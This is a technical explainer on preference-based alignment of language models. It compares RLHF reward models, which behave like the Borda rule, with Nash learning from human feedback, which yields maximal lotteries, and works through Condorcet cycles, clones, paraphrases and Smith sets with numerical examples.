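# Aligning language models to pairwise preferences without a reward model: when several answers survive

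## Pairwise preferences, reward models and majority cycles

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. Much of this adjustment relies on pairwise preferences, which are collected by having a person read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to give each answer a score and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. Newer methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), don't use a score. They use the share of people who prefer one answer to another to find a way of answering that no other way of answering beats. Both approaches lead to the same answer when a single scale of scores explains people's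 choices, but they can lead to different answers when it doesn't.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. Learning from comparisons was attractive because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for success, but people can usually recognise the better of two attempts.

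### From choices to scores to a policy

Labellers sometimes rank several answers at once instead of comparing two. For *InstructGPT*, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of answers in it, so a ranking of four answers gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave thirty-six.

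A typical record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but nothing about the person who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a United States aid programme for low-income students, so training on the pooled choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This greatly harms the poorer students for a small benefit to the majority. Labellers can also disagree significantly even when they understand the task similarly and are trying to be consistent, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reported.

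The basic quantity in this subject is the pairwise preference P(y ≻ y'), which pools people's choices into the share who prefer answer y to answer y' for a given prompt. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. The margin is a share's distance from one half, so a preference of 70% has a margin of 20 points.

To get from shares to scores, RLHF fits a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a single number. The link between the numbers and the choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model:

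P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

The predicted share depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores imply a 50% share, a lead of one point implies 73% and a lead of two implies 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The remaining step changes the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Training starts from a reference model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples, and seeks the policy π that maximises

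(average score of the answers) − τ × KL(π ‖ reference)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The coefficient τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like that on which it was fitted, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy has an exact formula, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference model. As τ shrinks towards zero, the top-scoring answer's probability approaches one, even if its lead is slight.

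### A population with no majority choice

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and that the people concerned fall into three groups:

- 45% rank A over B over C.
- 30% rank B over C over A.
- 25% rank C over A over B.

The 45% and 25% groups rank A above B, so A beats B by 70 to 30. The 45% and 30% groups rank B above C, so B beats C by 75 to 25. The 30% and 25% groups rank C above A, so C beats A by 55 to 45. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle.

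Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Everyone in the population has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the combined rankings. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals hold circular preferences, but the case for taking cycles seriously doesn't depend on the answer. As Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a population's preferences can be circular even if none of its members' are. The textbook case has three groups of equal size, and every majority is two thirds. The unequal groups used here produce majorities of different sizes, which affect what each training method does.

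A Condorcet winner is an answer that wins a head-to-head majority vote against every other answer. The 45/30/25 population has none, because A loses to C, C loses to B, and B loses to A. If there are no ties, a population without a Condorcet winner must have a majority cycle. Cycles can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner, for example when three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Researchers disagree about how often cycles arise in practice.

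### When scores can reproduce the majorities

No reward model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce the majorities in this population. It would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy. This contradiction does not depend on the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the answer the majority prefers in each pair have the higher score. They prove that, when there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

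The "only if" half is the contradiction just given. For the other half, we construct the scores. We start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats the current answer. Because there are finitely many answers and no cycle, this process never revisits an answer, so it must stop at one that no other answer beats. Because there are no ties, that answer beats all the others. We give it the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the procedure on the rest. In every pair, the preferred answer then has the higher score.

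Liu and colleagues show that any cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so there is no need to search for longer ones. Suppose a longer cycle begins with y₁ beating y₂ and y₂ beating y₃. If y₃ beats y₁, these three form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

This equivalence concerns only the direction of each majority. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains the sizes, because its odds multiply along a chain. In the 45/30/25 population, A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, so under the model A should beat C at odds of 7 to 1, a share of 87.5%. The actual share is 45%. A population with no cycle can also break the multiplication rule, though less severely. Scores that match every majority then exist, but a Bradley–Terry fit may fail to find them.

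### Which answer a Bradley–Terry fit puts first

A fitting procedure returns scores whether or not the formula suits the data. The order in which it places the answers turns out to follow a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other answers:

- A: 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15
- B: 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05
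- C: 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a free choice of score for every answer, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly by Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to any one score improves the fit. This condition implies that each answer's predicted win shares, summed over its rivals, equal its actual win shares summed over the same rivals. The fit therefore matches every answer's total even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Because a higher score always means a higher total, the fit ranks answers by these totals, which are their Borda scores.

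In the 45/30/25 population the fitted scores come out at about 0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Pair | Share in the population | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| A over C | 45% | 62% |

A's two implied shares add up to 1.15, as they must, but the fit has shrunk two large majorities and reversed the third majority. RLHF then trains the policy on these scores. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the policy chooses A about 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25% with a penalty of τ = 1, and about 79%, 20% and 1% with τ = 0.1. Without a penalty, it always chooses A, although 55% of people prefer C to A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accordingly equate unpenalised RLHF with the "maximal Borda rule", which always picks the answer with the highest Borda score.

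The theorem's conditions matter, especially the one about even sampling. When some answers appear in the comparisons more often than others, the fitted rewards rank answers by a weighted Borda score, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) expresses as an answer's average win share against the answers sampled in the data. If C makes up 60% of the sampled answers and A and B 20% each, B ranks first because it does best against C. If A makes up 90% and the other two 5% each, C ranks first. Any of the three answers can therefore rank first, depending on the sampling, even if nobody's preferences change. Munos and colleagues count this dependence on the sampled answers among the main drawbacks of reward models.

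Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently, because they are neural networks in which all the scores share the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under such a restriction, one answer can be ranked below another even when everyone prefers the first. The Borda result is best read as a description of RLHF under ideal conditions.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the 45/30/25 population every answer wins one contest, so the scores are equal and penalised training leaves the reference model unchanged. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related finding by Xiao and colleagues that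 RLHF selects a Condorcet winner, whenever there is one, if only one person labels each comparison. With a single label per pair, every observed share is 0 or 1, so an answer that wins all its recorded contests comes first. That answer may not be the population's Condorcet winner, because one person's label can go against the majority.

### How the rule can miss a Condorcet winner

RLHF can fail to choose the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, known as the Condorcet winner. This is a clearer fault than choosing A in a cycle, where no answer is obviously right. Liu and colleagues give a small example, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) retells with colours. Two of five labellers rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three to two. Counting wins over all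 pairs gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs puts red first, and unpenalised RLHF gives only red.

The majorities here do not form a cycle. Scores that place blue above red and red above green would reproduce every majority, so the problem is the fitting rule rather than the use of scores. Red finishes ahead of blue because all five labellers prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Without the comparisons to green, blue would win, so green changes the outcome although nobody ranks it first.

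Whether red is the wrong choice is debatable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers and marking down polarising ones. Red fits that description because no labeller ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. Someone who wants a compromise may well prefer red. The remaining objection is that developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model have seldom chosen the Borda rule on its merits. They use the model to estimate how good the answers are, and adopt the voting rule as a side effect.

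### The preference game

The alternative to scoring treats the choice of an answer as a game. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, which is the same kind of cycle as in the 45/30/25 population. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player who always shows rock loses to one who always shows paper, and any other fixed choice can be beaten the same way. A player with a mixed strategy instead chooses at random with set probabilities. If each sign has a probability of one third, the player is equally likely to win, lose or draw, whatever the opponent does. When both players use this strategy, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

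In the game for a given prompt, two players each submit an answer, and a randomly drawn person picks between them. A player's payoff is the margin, the share of people who prefer that player's answer minus one half. In the 45/30/25 population, A's margin is 20 points against B, B's is 25 against C, and C's is 5 against A. One player's gain equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A policy that gives several answers positive probability is a mixed strategy in this game, or a mixed policy for short. NLHF searches for the policy whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible, which is an equilibrium policy of the game. For the 45/30/25 population, this policy gives all three answers positive but unequal probabilities.

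An answer's Borda score measures how well it does against a rival drawn at random from the available answers. In this game, the Borda rule therefore picks the best response to an opponent who answers at random. That response is A, which would lose to an opponent who always answered C. The equilibrium policy has to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

### What "without a reward model" means

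NLHF requires pairwise preferences, but no developer can ask a whole population about every pair of answers a language model might produce. In practice, NLHF therefore usually still involves fitting a model of human judgement, called a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, then training it further on human choices. A preference model's predictions do not have to come from one score per answer, so it can return 70%, 75% and 55% for the three pairs of the cycle. In principle, its predictions also do not depend on how often each answer appears in the data, though a model fitted to few examples of a pair may predict that pair badly. NLHF thus removes the single score per answer but still relies on a learned model that can make errors.

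Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is easy to mistake for a member of the same family, because it trains the policy straight from the recorded choices and fits no separate reward model. Its starting point is the exact form of the best RLHF policy. Turned around, that formula expresses an answer's score through the policy itself:

r(y) = τ × log(π(y) / reference probability of y) + a constant

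The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between scores. One can therefore fit the policy directly to people's choices. The policy still implies a score for each answer, given by how much training has raised or lowered that answer's probability, and the method still assumes that one score per answer explains people's choices.

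The Borda result therefore also applies to DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, the more likely a random person is to prefer an answer to one drawn from the dataset, the more DPO increases that answer's probability relative to the reference model. Trained on evenly sampled pairs from the 45/30/25 population, DPO would raise A the most, as RLHF does.

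## The case for a mix of answers that no other answer beats

In the 45/30/25 population, if a policy always gives the same answer, a majority prefers a particular alternative. Supporters of NLHF want a policy that no alternative beats in this way, and one mixed policy meets that standard.

### Why the best guarantee is one half

For two policies π and π', P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π'. Munos and colleagues define the target of NLHF as the policy that achieves

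max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The inner minimum is a policy's worst result against any rival, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst result is highest. To find a policy's worst result, we only need to test it against rivals that always give the same answer. A rival that mixes answers gets an average of their results, so it cannot do better than the best answer in its mix.

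No policy can guarantee more than one half, because every policy scores exactly one half against a copy of itself. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that some policy does guarantee one half. The theorem states that in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the highest score v that one player can guarantee equals the lowest score to which the other player can hold them. Both players here have the same moves and payoffs, so the opponent can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v is one half. Every population thus has at least one policy that no rival beats, although some rivals may draw with it.

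### Solving a cycle of three

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Write m(AB) for A's margin over B, m(BC) for B's margin over C and m(CA) for C's margin over A. A mixed policy gives the three answers with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Its average margins against the single answers are:

- against A: p(C) × m(CA) − p(B) × m(AB)
- against B: p(A) × m(AB) − p(C) × m(BC)
- against C: p(B) × m(BC) − p(A) × m(CA)

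At the equilibrium none of these can be negative. A policy that leaves out one of the answers always fails this test. If it uses only A and B, for example, it loses to A unless it always gives A, and then it loses to C. So all three probabilities are positive. If we weight the three margins by p(A), p(B) and p(C) and add them up, the total is zero, because the policy draws with itself. A positive margin against one answer would therefore force a negative margin against another, so all three must be exactly zero. Solving the equations gives

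p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = m(BC) : m(CA) : m(AB)

The equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. In the 45/30/25 population, m(AB), m(BC) and m(CA) are 20, 25 and 5 points, so the policy gives A with probability 25/50 (50%), B with 5/50 (10%) and C with 20/50 (40%). The table shows how this policy does against each single answer, counting a contest between two identical answers as half a win.

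| Rival answer | From A (50%) | From B (10%) | From C (40%) | Share who prefer the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 3% | 22% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 22.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 50% |

By comparison, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time scores only 45% against A.

B has a small share because A and C nearly tie. Against a rival that always gives B, A gains 20 points and C loses 25, so the policy breaks even when it gives A and C in the ratio five to four. If it gave only those two answers, it would lose slightly to a rival that always gives C. Adding a little of B, which beats C by a wide margin, offsets that loss.

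The equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the margins. If 52% preferred A to B, 52.5% preferred B to C and 50.5% preferred C to A, every margin would be a tenth as large and the equilibrium would still be 50%, 10% and 40%. A population close to indifference can get the same mix as one that is sharply divided. The probabilities also differ from the shares of people who rank each answer first.

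### From voting theory to language models

The idea comes from voting theory. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name "maximal lottery", a probability mix of options that no other mix beats on average. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, not its size. His version would give each answer in the 45/30/25 population a probability of one third. Fishburn's broader definition also allowed payoffs that depend on the margins.

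Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the rule independently. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also relates the rule to Nash averaging, a method of rating game-playing programs that solves a similar game but can use arbitrary scores instead of vote margins.

Machine-learning researchers reached the same idea through the "dueling bandits" problem. A search engine, for instance, can show a user a blend of two orderings of its results and observe which one the user favours, but not how good either is on an absolute scale. Most earlier work assumed that one option beats all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption and proposed the "von Neumann winner", a randomised choice that has at least an even chance of winning against every option.

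Dudík and colleagues also considered choices that depend on the situation, as a language model's answer depends on the prompt. If a policy can treat every prompt separately, the equilibrium solves a separate game for each prompt. The guarantee is weaker if the policy must come from a restricted set. The equilibrium is then a mix of policies from that set, which scores at least one half on average across prompts against rivals from the same set but may lose on a particular prompt.

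Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2023. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* then proved that the NLHF policy, without a KL penalty, is the maximal lottery. The proof has to account for people who are indifferent between two answers, because a maximal lottery counts each of them as half a vote for each answer, whereas a labeller normally has to pick one. If indifferent labellers pick at random, their recorded choices split evenly and the result is the same. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the recorded shares are biased, so developers need to randomise the order. A KL penalty pulls the equilibrium towards the reference model, so the NLHF policy then generally differs from the maximal lottery.

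Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing by lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but find it better suited to recurring decisions, such as where colleagues should have lunch or which song an internet radio station should play next. A language model that answers the same question for thousands of people is more like the radio station than the election, although a person who asks only once still sees only one answer.

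### How the answer changes when the population changes

Munos and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with an example of three answers and three types of people. Each type is indifferent about two of the three pairs and has a firm preference about the third:

- Type 1 prefers the second answer to the first.
- Type 2 prefers the first answer to the third.
- Type 3 prefers the third answer to the second.

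When the types are equally common, the majorities form a balanced cycle and the equilibrium gives each answer with probability 1/3. If type 1 instead makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and each other type makes up 1/3 + ε/2, the equilibrium gives the first two answers with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third with probability 1/3 − ε.

With ε equal to one percentage point, type 1 makes up about 32.3% of the population. The first answer has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a penalty always gives it. If type 1 makes up 34.3%, RLHF always gives the second answer. The same shift changes each equilibrium probability by at most two percentage points. Munos and colleagues consider this near-even mix "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than a single answer that depends on such a small imbalance.

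The contrast is strongest when RLHF has no penalty. With a penalty of τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, RLHF gives the answers about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time in the first population, and about 30%, 37% and 33% in the second. The policy still changes too much between the two populations, but it no longer switches from one answer to another.

The equilibrium can also jump when only one person in a hundred changes preference. Suppose we keep the first two majorities in the 45/30/25 population and vary only the share who prefer C to A. At 50.5%, the equilibrium gives A about 55% of the time, B 1% and C 44%. At 49.5%, A beats both other answers and the equilibrium gives only A. The stability in Munos and colleagues' example depends on all three majorities being well away from a tie.

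### Computing the mix

For a short list of answers, finding the equilibrium is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem in which one maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities p(y) and a guaranteed score v:

- maximise v
- subject to: for every rival answer y', the sum of p(y) × P(y ≻ y') over all answers y is at least v
- and: the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one.

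We only need to check single answers as rivals, so there is one constraint for each rival answer. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), which calls the game the "Condorcet game", notes that a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options. The solution is usually unique, and is guaranteed to be when an odd number of voters have strict rankings. An exact tie between two answers can make many mixes equally good.

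Language models have too many possible answers to list them all, along with the preferences between them. A thousand candidate answers already form 499,500 pairs, and a model that builds its text from 50,000 word fragments has about 10^470 possible texts of 100 fragments. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that a mix over a constant number of candidates can approximate a maximal lottery, however many candidates there are. But nobody can list every text to find those few candidates, so NLHF trains a model towards the equilibrium using answers the model generates.

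### The properties that single it out

Supporters of maximal lotteries defend the rule by the conditions it satisfies. One is Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. Maximal lotteries satisfy this condition because a policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to the Condorcet winner. Ideal RLHF fails it because it follows the Borda rule.

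Population consistency requires that if a rule chooses the same mix for each of two separate groups of people, it also chooses that mix for the combined group. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the margins in the combined group are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so a mix that loses to no answer in either group loses to none in the combined group. The Borda rule also satisfies population consistency, but Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule can satisfy both this and Condorcet consistency without using probabilities.

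In practice, population consistency is a weaker requirement than it may seem. It constrains the merged group only when the two original groups produce exactly the same probabilities, which groups with cyclic majorities will rarely do. It is most useful when both groups have the same Condorcet winner.

The third condition is that adding an exact copy of one answer, which voting theorists call a clone, should not change the probabilities of the others. Suppose we add a second copy of C to the answers the 45/30/25 population compares. The Borda scores become 1.60 for A, 1.80 for B and 1.30 for each copy of C. RLHF without a penalty, trained on evenly sampled pairs, therefore switches from A to B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The equilibrium still gives A 50% and B 10%, and the two copies of C share the remaining 40%. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents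 using Social Choice Theory*, compared nine voting methods for ranking AI systems and found that only maximal lotteries satisfied all three conditions.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency, a stronger condition on duplicates. Under composition consistency, a set of duplicates must receive the same total probability as a single copy would, and the rule must divide that total as it would if the duplicates were the only options. The theorem also assumes some background conditions, including that the rule responds continuously to changes in the population, in a sense that permits jumps at ties, and that it almost always returns a single mix.

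A second version of the theorem replaces composition consistency with two conditions, indifference to exact duplicates and Condorcet consistency, which makes it easier to see where someone could disagree. Without Condorcet consistency, the remaining conditions also allow a rule that picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, this rule gives that answer 60% of the time, whereas a maximal lottery always gives it. Someone who thinks the minority's answer should sometimes appear will reject Condorcet consistency, which the theorem assumes without justifying.

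Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the result in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. The original proof described a population by the fraction of people with each ranking. The new proof works with a finite number of voters, uses a weaker continuity condition and allows any real-valued probabilities. Brandl and Brandt also showed that the theorem fails without some of its assumptions, such as continuity, but they could not settle whether it needs the assumption that copying the whole electorate leaves the outcome unchanged.

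The theorem requires an infinite supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt report that for any finite supply of at least five, some other rule also satisfies both main conditions and sometimes returns mixes that are not maximal lotteries. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so the uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply to it. This probably matters little in practice, because any rule that meets the conditions still returns approximately maximal lotteries, according to Brandl and Brandt.

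*Jackpot!* also credits maximal lotteries with a probabilistic form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, the idea that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. Removing an answer that has zero probability leaves the mix unchanged, so adding an answer that gets zero probability cannot affect the choice the way green did in the colour example. Removing an answer that has positive probability can change the mix substantially. For the 45/30/25 population, the equilibrium gives A 50% of the time and B only 10%, but if B is removed, it always gives C.

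### Paraphrases

Language models seldom repeat an answer exactly, but they produce many paraphrases. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give the example of a response in which a synonym replaces one adjective. Halpern and colleagues say that such near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery even when they are arbitrarily close to the original. If so, indifference to exact duplicates may have little practical value.

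How serious this is depends on whether we count wordings or messages. Suppose the 45/30/25 population can also choose A′, a paraphrase of A. 69% of people prefer A′ to B, compared with 70% for A, and 46% prefer A′ to C, compared with 45% for A. When choosing between A′ and A, 51% prefer A′. The equilibrium becomes about 52% A′, 8% B and 40% C, with no A. These one-point differences remove the most common answer, but the share of the message that A and A′ have in common rises only from 50% to 52%.

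More paraphrases would not make the shift larger. We can treat all the versions of A as a pool and average their margins, weighted by how often the equilibrium gives each version. Contests within the pool cancel out, so the formula for three answers applies to the pool, B and C. If every version's margins against B and C are within one point of A's, the pool beats B by between 19 and 21 points and loses to C by between 4 and 6. The pool's total probability must then lie between 48% and 52%, however many versions it contains.

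This protection disappears when the main contests are as close as the contests between paraphrases. In the near-indifferent population described earlier, with majorities of 52%, 52.5% and 50.5%, the equilibrium is also 50% A, 10% B and 40% C. If we add a paraphrase A′ that differs from A by the same amounts as before, it beats B with 51%, C with 50.5% and A with 51%. A′ is now a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium gives only A′, and the probability of the message that A and A′ share rises from 50% to 100%. If all the margins in this example shrink together, the same jump occurs with a paraphrase arbitrarily close to A. Halpern and colleagues' warning therefore applies to messages as well as wordings, but only where people are almost evenly split.

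A supporter of the equilibrium can reply that A′ deserves to win because a majority prefers it to each alternative. That defence depends on the developer knowing the true shares. In practice the shares are estimates from a preference model, and an error of one point in the contest between A′ and C would be enough to leave no Condorcet winner.

Many voting rules are sensitive to near-duplicates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines single-winner rules that are immune to exact duplicates and finds that, with four or more candidates, none is immune to near-duplicates in general. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward-model training is not robust to near-duplicates either. In a case study, they had language models write and judge answers to one prompt, and adding near-duplicates significantly changed the fitted rewards. They propose giving less weight to answers that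 closely resemble others, which makes the fitted rewards robust, but a developer must first decide how to measure resemblance.

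## When the equilibrium holds one answer and when it holds several

The equilibrium policy for the 45/30/25 population gives three answers, but for the five labellers in the colour example it always gives blue, because blue is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, an equilibrium that always gives the same answer exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that it is then the only equilibrium.

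### The proof

As before, a policy is an equilibrium if it scores at least one half against each individual answer. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) gives the same test for variants of rock-paper-scissors. The theorem then follows in three steps.

1. Suppose there is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives it scores more than one half against every other answer and exactly one half against the winner itself, so this policy is an equilibrium.
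2. Suppose instead that always giving some answer y is an equilibrium. This policy scores at least one half against every other answer. Because there are no ties, it scores more than one half, so y is a Condorcet winner.
3. Finally, suppose there is a Condorcet winner but a policy sometimes gives another answer. A rival that always gives the winner draws with the policy when both give the winner and has a majority the rest of the time. The rival therefore scores more than one half overall, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

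Strictly, an equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the two might differ. Liu and colleagues show, however, that if two policies form an equilibrium, each also forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself.

Most of the theorem was already known in game theory. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper call a game "generalized rock-paper-scissors" if every move loses to some other move. They prove that a symmetric zero-sum game has a single-move equilibrium if and only if it is not of this kind. Without ties, a preference game is of this kind exactly when it has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues credit this result and present the uniqueness of the equilibrium as their addition.

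Duersch and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a single-move equilibrium. Suppose that the answers to a prompt differ only in length, and that against any given rival, the share of people who prefer an answer rises with its length up to some point and then falls. Then there is a length that no other length beats. The condition allows the best length to differ from one rival to the next. If a population has no Condorcet winner and no ties, no ordering of its answers, by length or any other quality, satisfies the condition.

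### Why a mix needs at least three answers

No rival can beat an equilibrium policy, so such a policy cannot mix just two answers, y₁ and y₂, when a majority prefers y₁. A rival that always gives y₁ would tie when the policy gives y₁ and win a majority when it gives y₂, so it would beat the policy overall.

Likewise, if one answer in a larger mix beat all the others in it, a rival that always gave that answer would beat the mix. So an equilibrium mix has no Condorcet winner among its answers. Without ties, those answers must include a cycle, which takes at least three answers.

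Duersch and colleagues point out that matching pennies, a well-known game in which players mix two moves, isn't a counterexample because it isn't symmetric. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The preference game is symmetric because both players want to give the answer that more people prefer.

### A cycle below the winner

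The equilibrium can hold a single answer even when preferences contain a cycle, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of four answers. Each cell in the table gives the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | over y₁ | over y₂ | over y₃ | over y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

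Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, so no scores can reproduce all the majority preferences. But y₄ beats all three, so the equilibrium gives only y₄.

Without y₄, the margins around the cycle would be 1, 1 and 4 points, and the equilibrium would give y₁ and y₃ one sixth of the time each and y₂ two thirds of the time. Adding y₄ removes all three answers from the policy, although y₄ beats y₃ by only one point. RLHF without a penalty would also choose y₄ if trained on evenly sampled pairs, because y₄ has the highest Borda score. Evidence that people's preferences contain cycles therefore doesn't show that NLHF would produce varied answers, or even that it would differ from RLHF, because one answer may still beat all the others.

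### Ranked groups and the Smith set

Liu and colleagues make "at the top" precise by dividing the answers into ranked groups. Every answer in a higher group beats every answer in a lower one. Each group is either a single answer or a set of answers with a cycle running through all of them. They prove that, without ties, every population has exactly one such division. In the table above, the higher group is y₄ alone and the lower group is the other three answers. If everyone in the 45/30/25 population also ranked D fourth and E last, A, B and C would form the highest group, D the next and E the lowest.

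To see why the division always exists, take the longest cycle and any answer y outside it. If y beat some members of the cycle and lost to others, some member that beats y would be followed by one that y beats. Placing y between them would make a longer cycle, which is impossible. So y beats every member or loses to every member. An answer above the cycle also beats every answer below it, because otherwise those two answers and the cycle's members would form a longer cycle. The cycle is therefore one complete group, and we can repeat this on the answers above it and on those below it. Once there are no cycles left, the remaining answers form a ranking.

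The highest group is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of answers that each beat every answer outside the set. It contains one answer when there is a Condorcet winner and at least three otherwise. To find it, Liu and colleagues sort the answers by how many majority contests they win and put the top one in the set. If an answer further down beats one already in the set, they add it and everything ranked above it. They stop when no outside answer beats a member. The computation grows with the square of the number of answers.

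Only answers in the Smith set can appear in an equilibrium. Suppose a policy gives Smith-set answers 90% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. We can build a rival by removing the other answers and scaling up the probabilities of those that remain. When the policy gives a Smith-set answer, the rival faces its own mix of answers, so it wins half the time on average. When the policy gives another answer, the rival is preferred by a majority, because every answer in the Smith set beats every answer outside it. Overall, the rival wins more than half the time. The same argument works for any other split. If the policy gives no Smith-set answers, any Smith-set answer beats it.

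### A cycle of four that leaves one answer out

An answer in the Smith set can still have zero probability. Liu and colleagues show this with a second table, in which every majority is two thirds.

| | over y₁ | over y₂ | over y₃ | over y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

The four answers form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄, and y₄ beats y₁, so the Smith set contains all of them. But the only equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to each of y₁, y₂ and y₃ and zero to y₄. This mix is preferred half the time to each of those three answers and 5/9 of the time to y₄.

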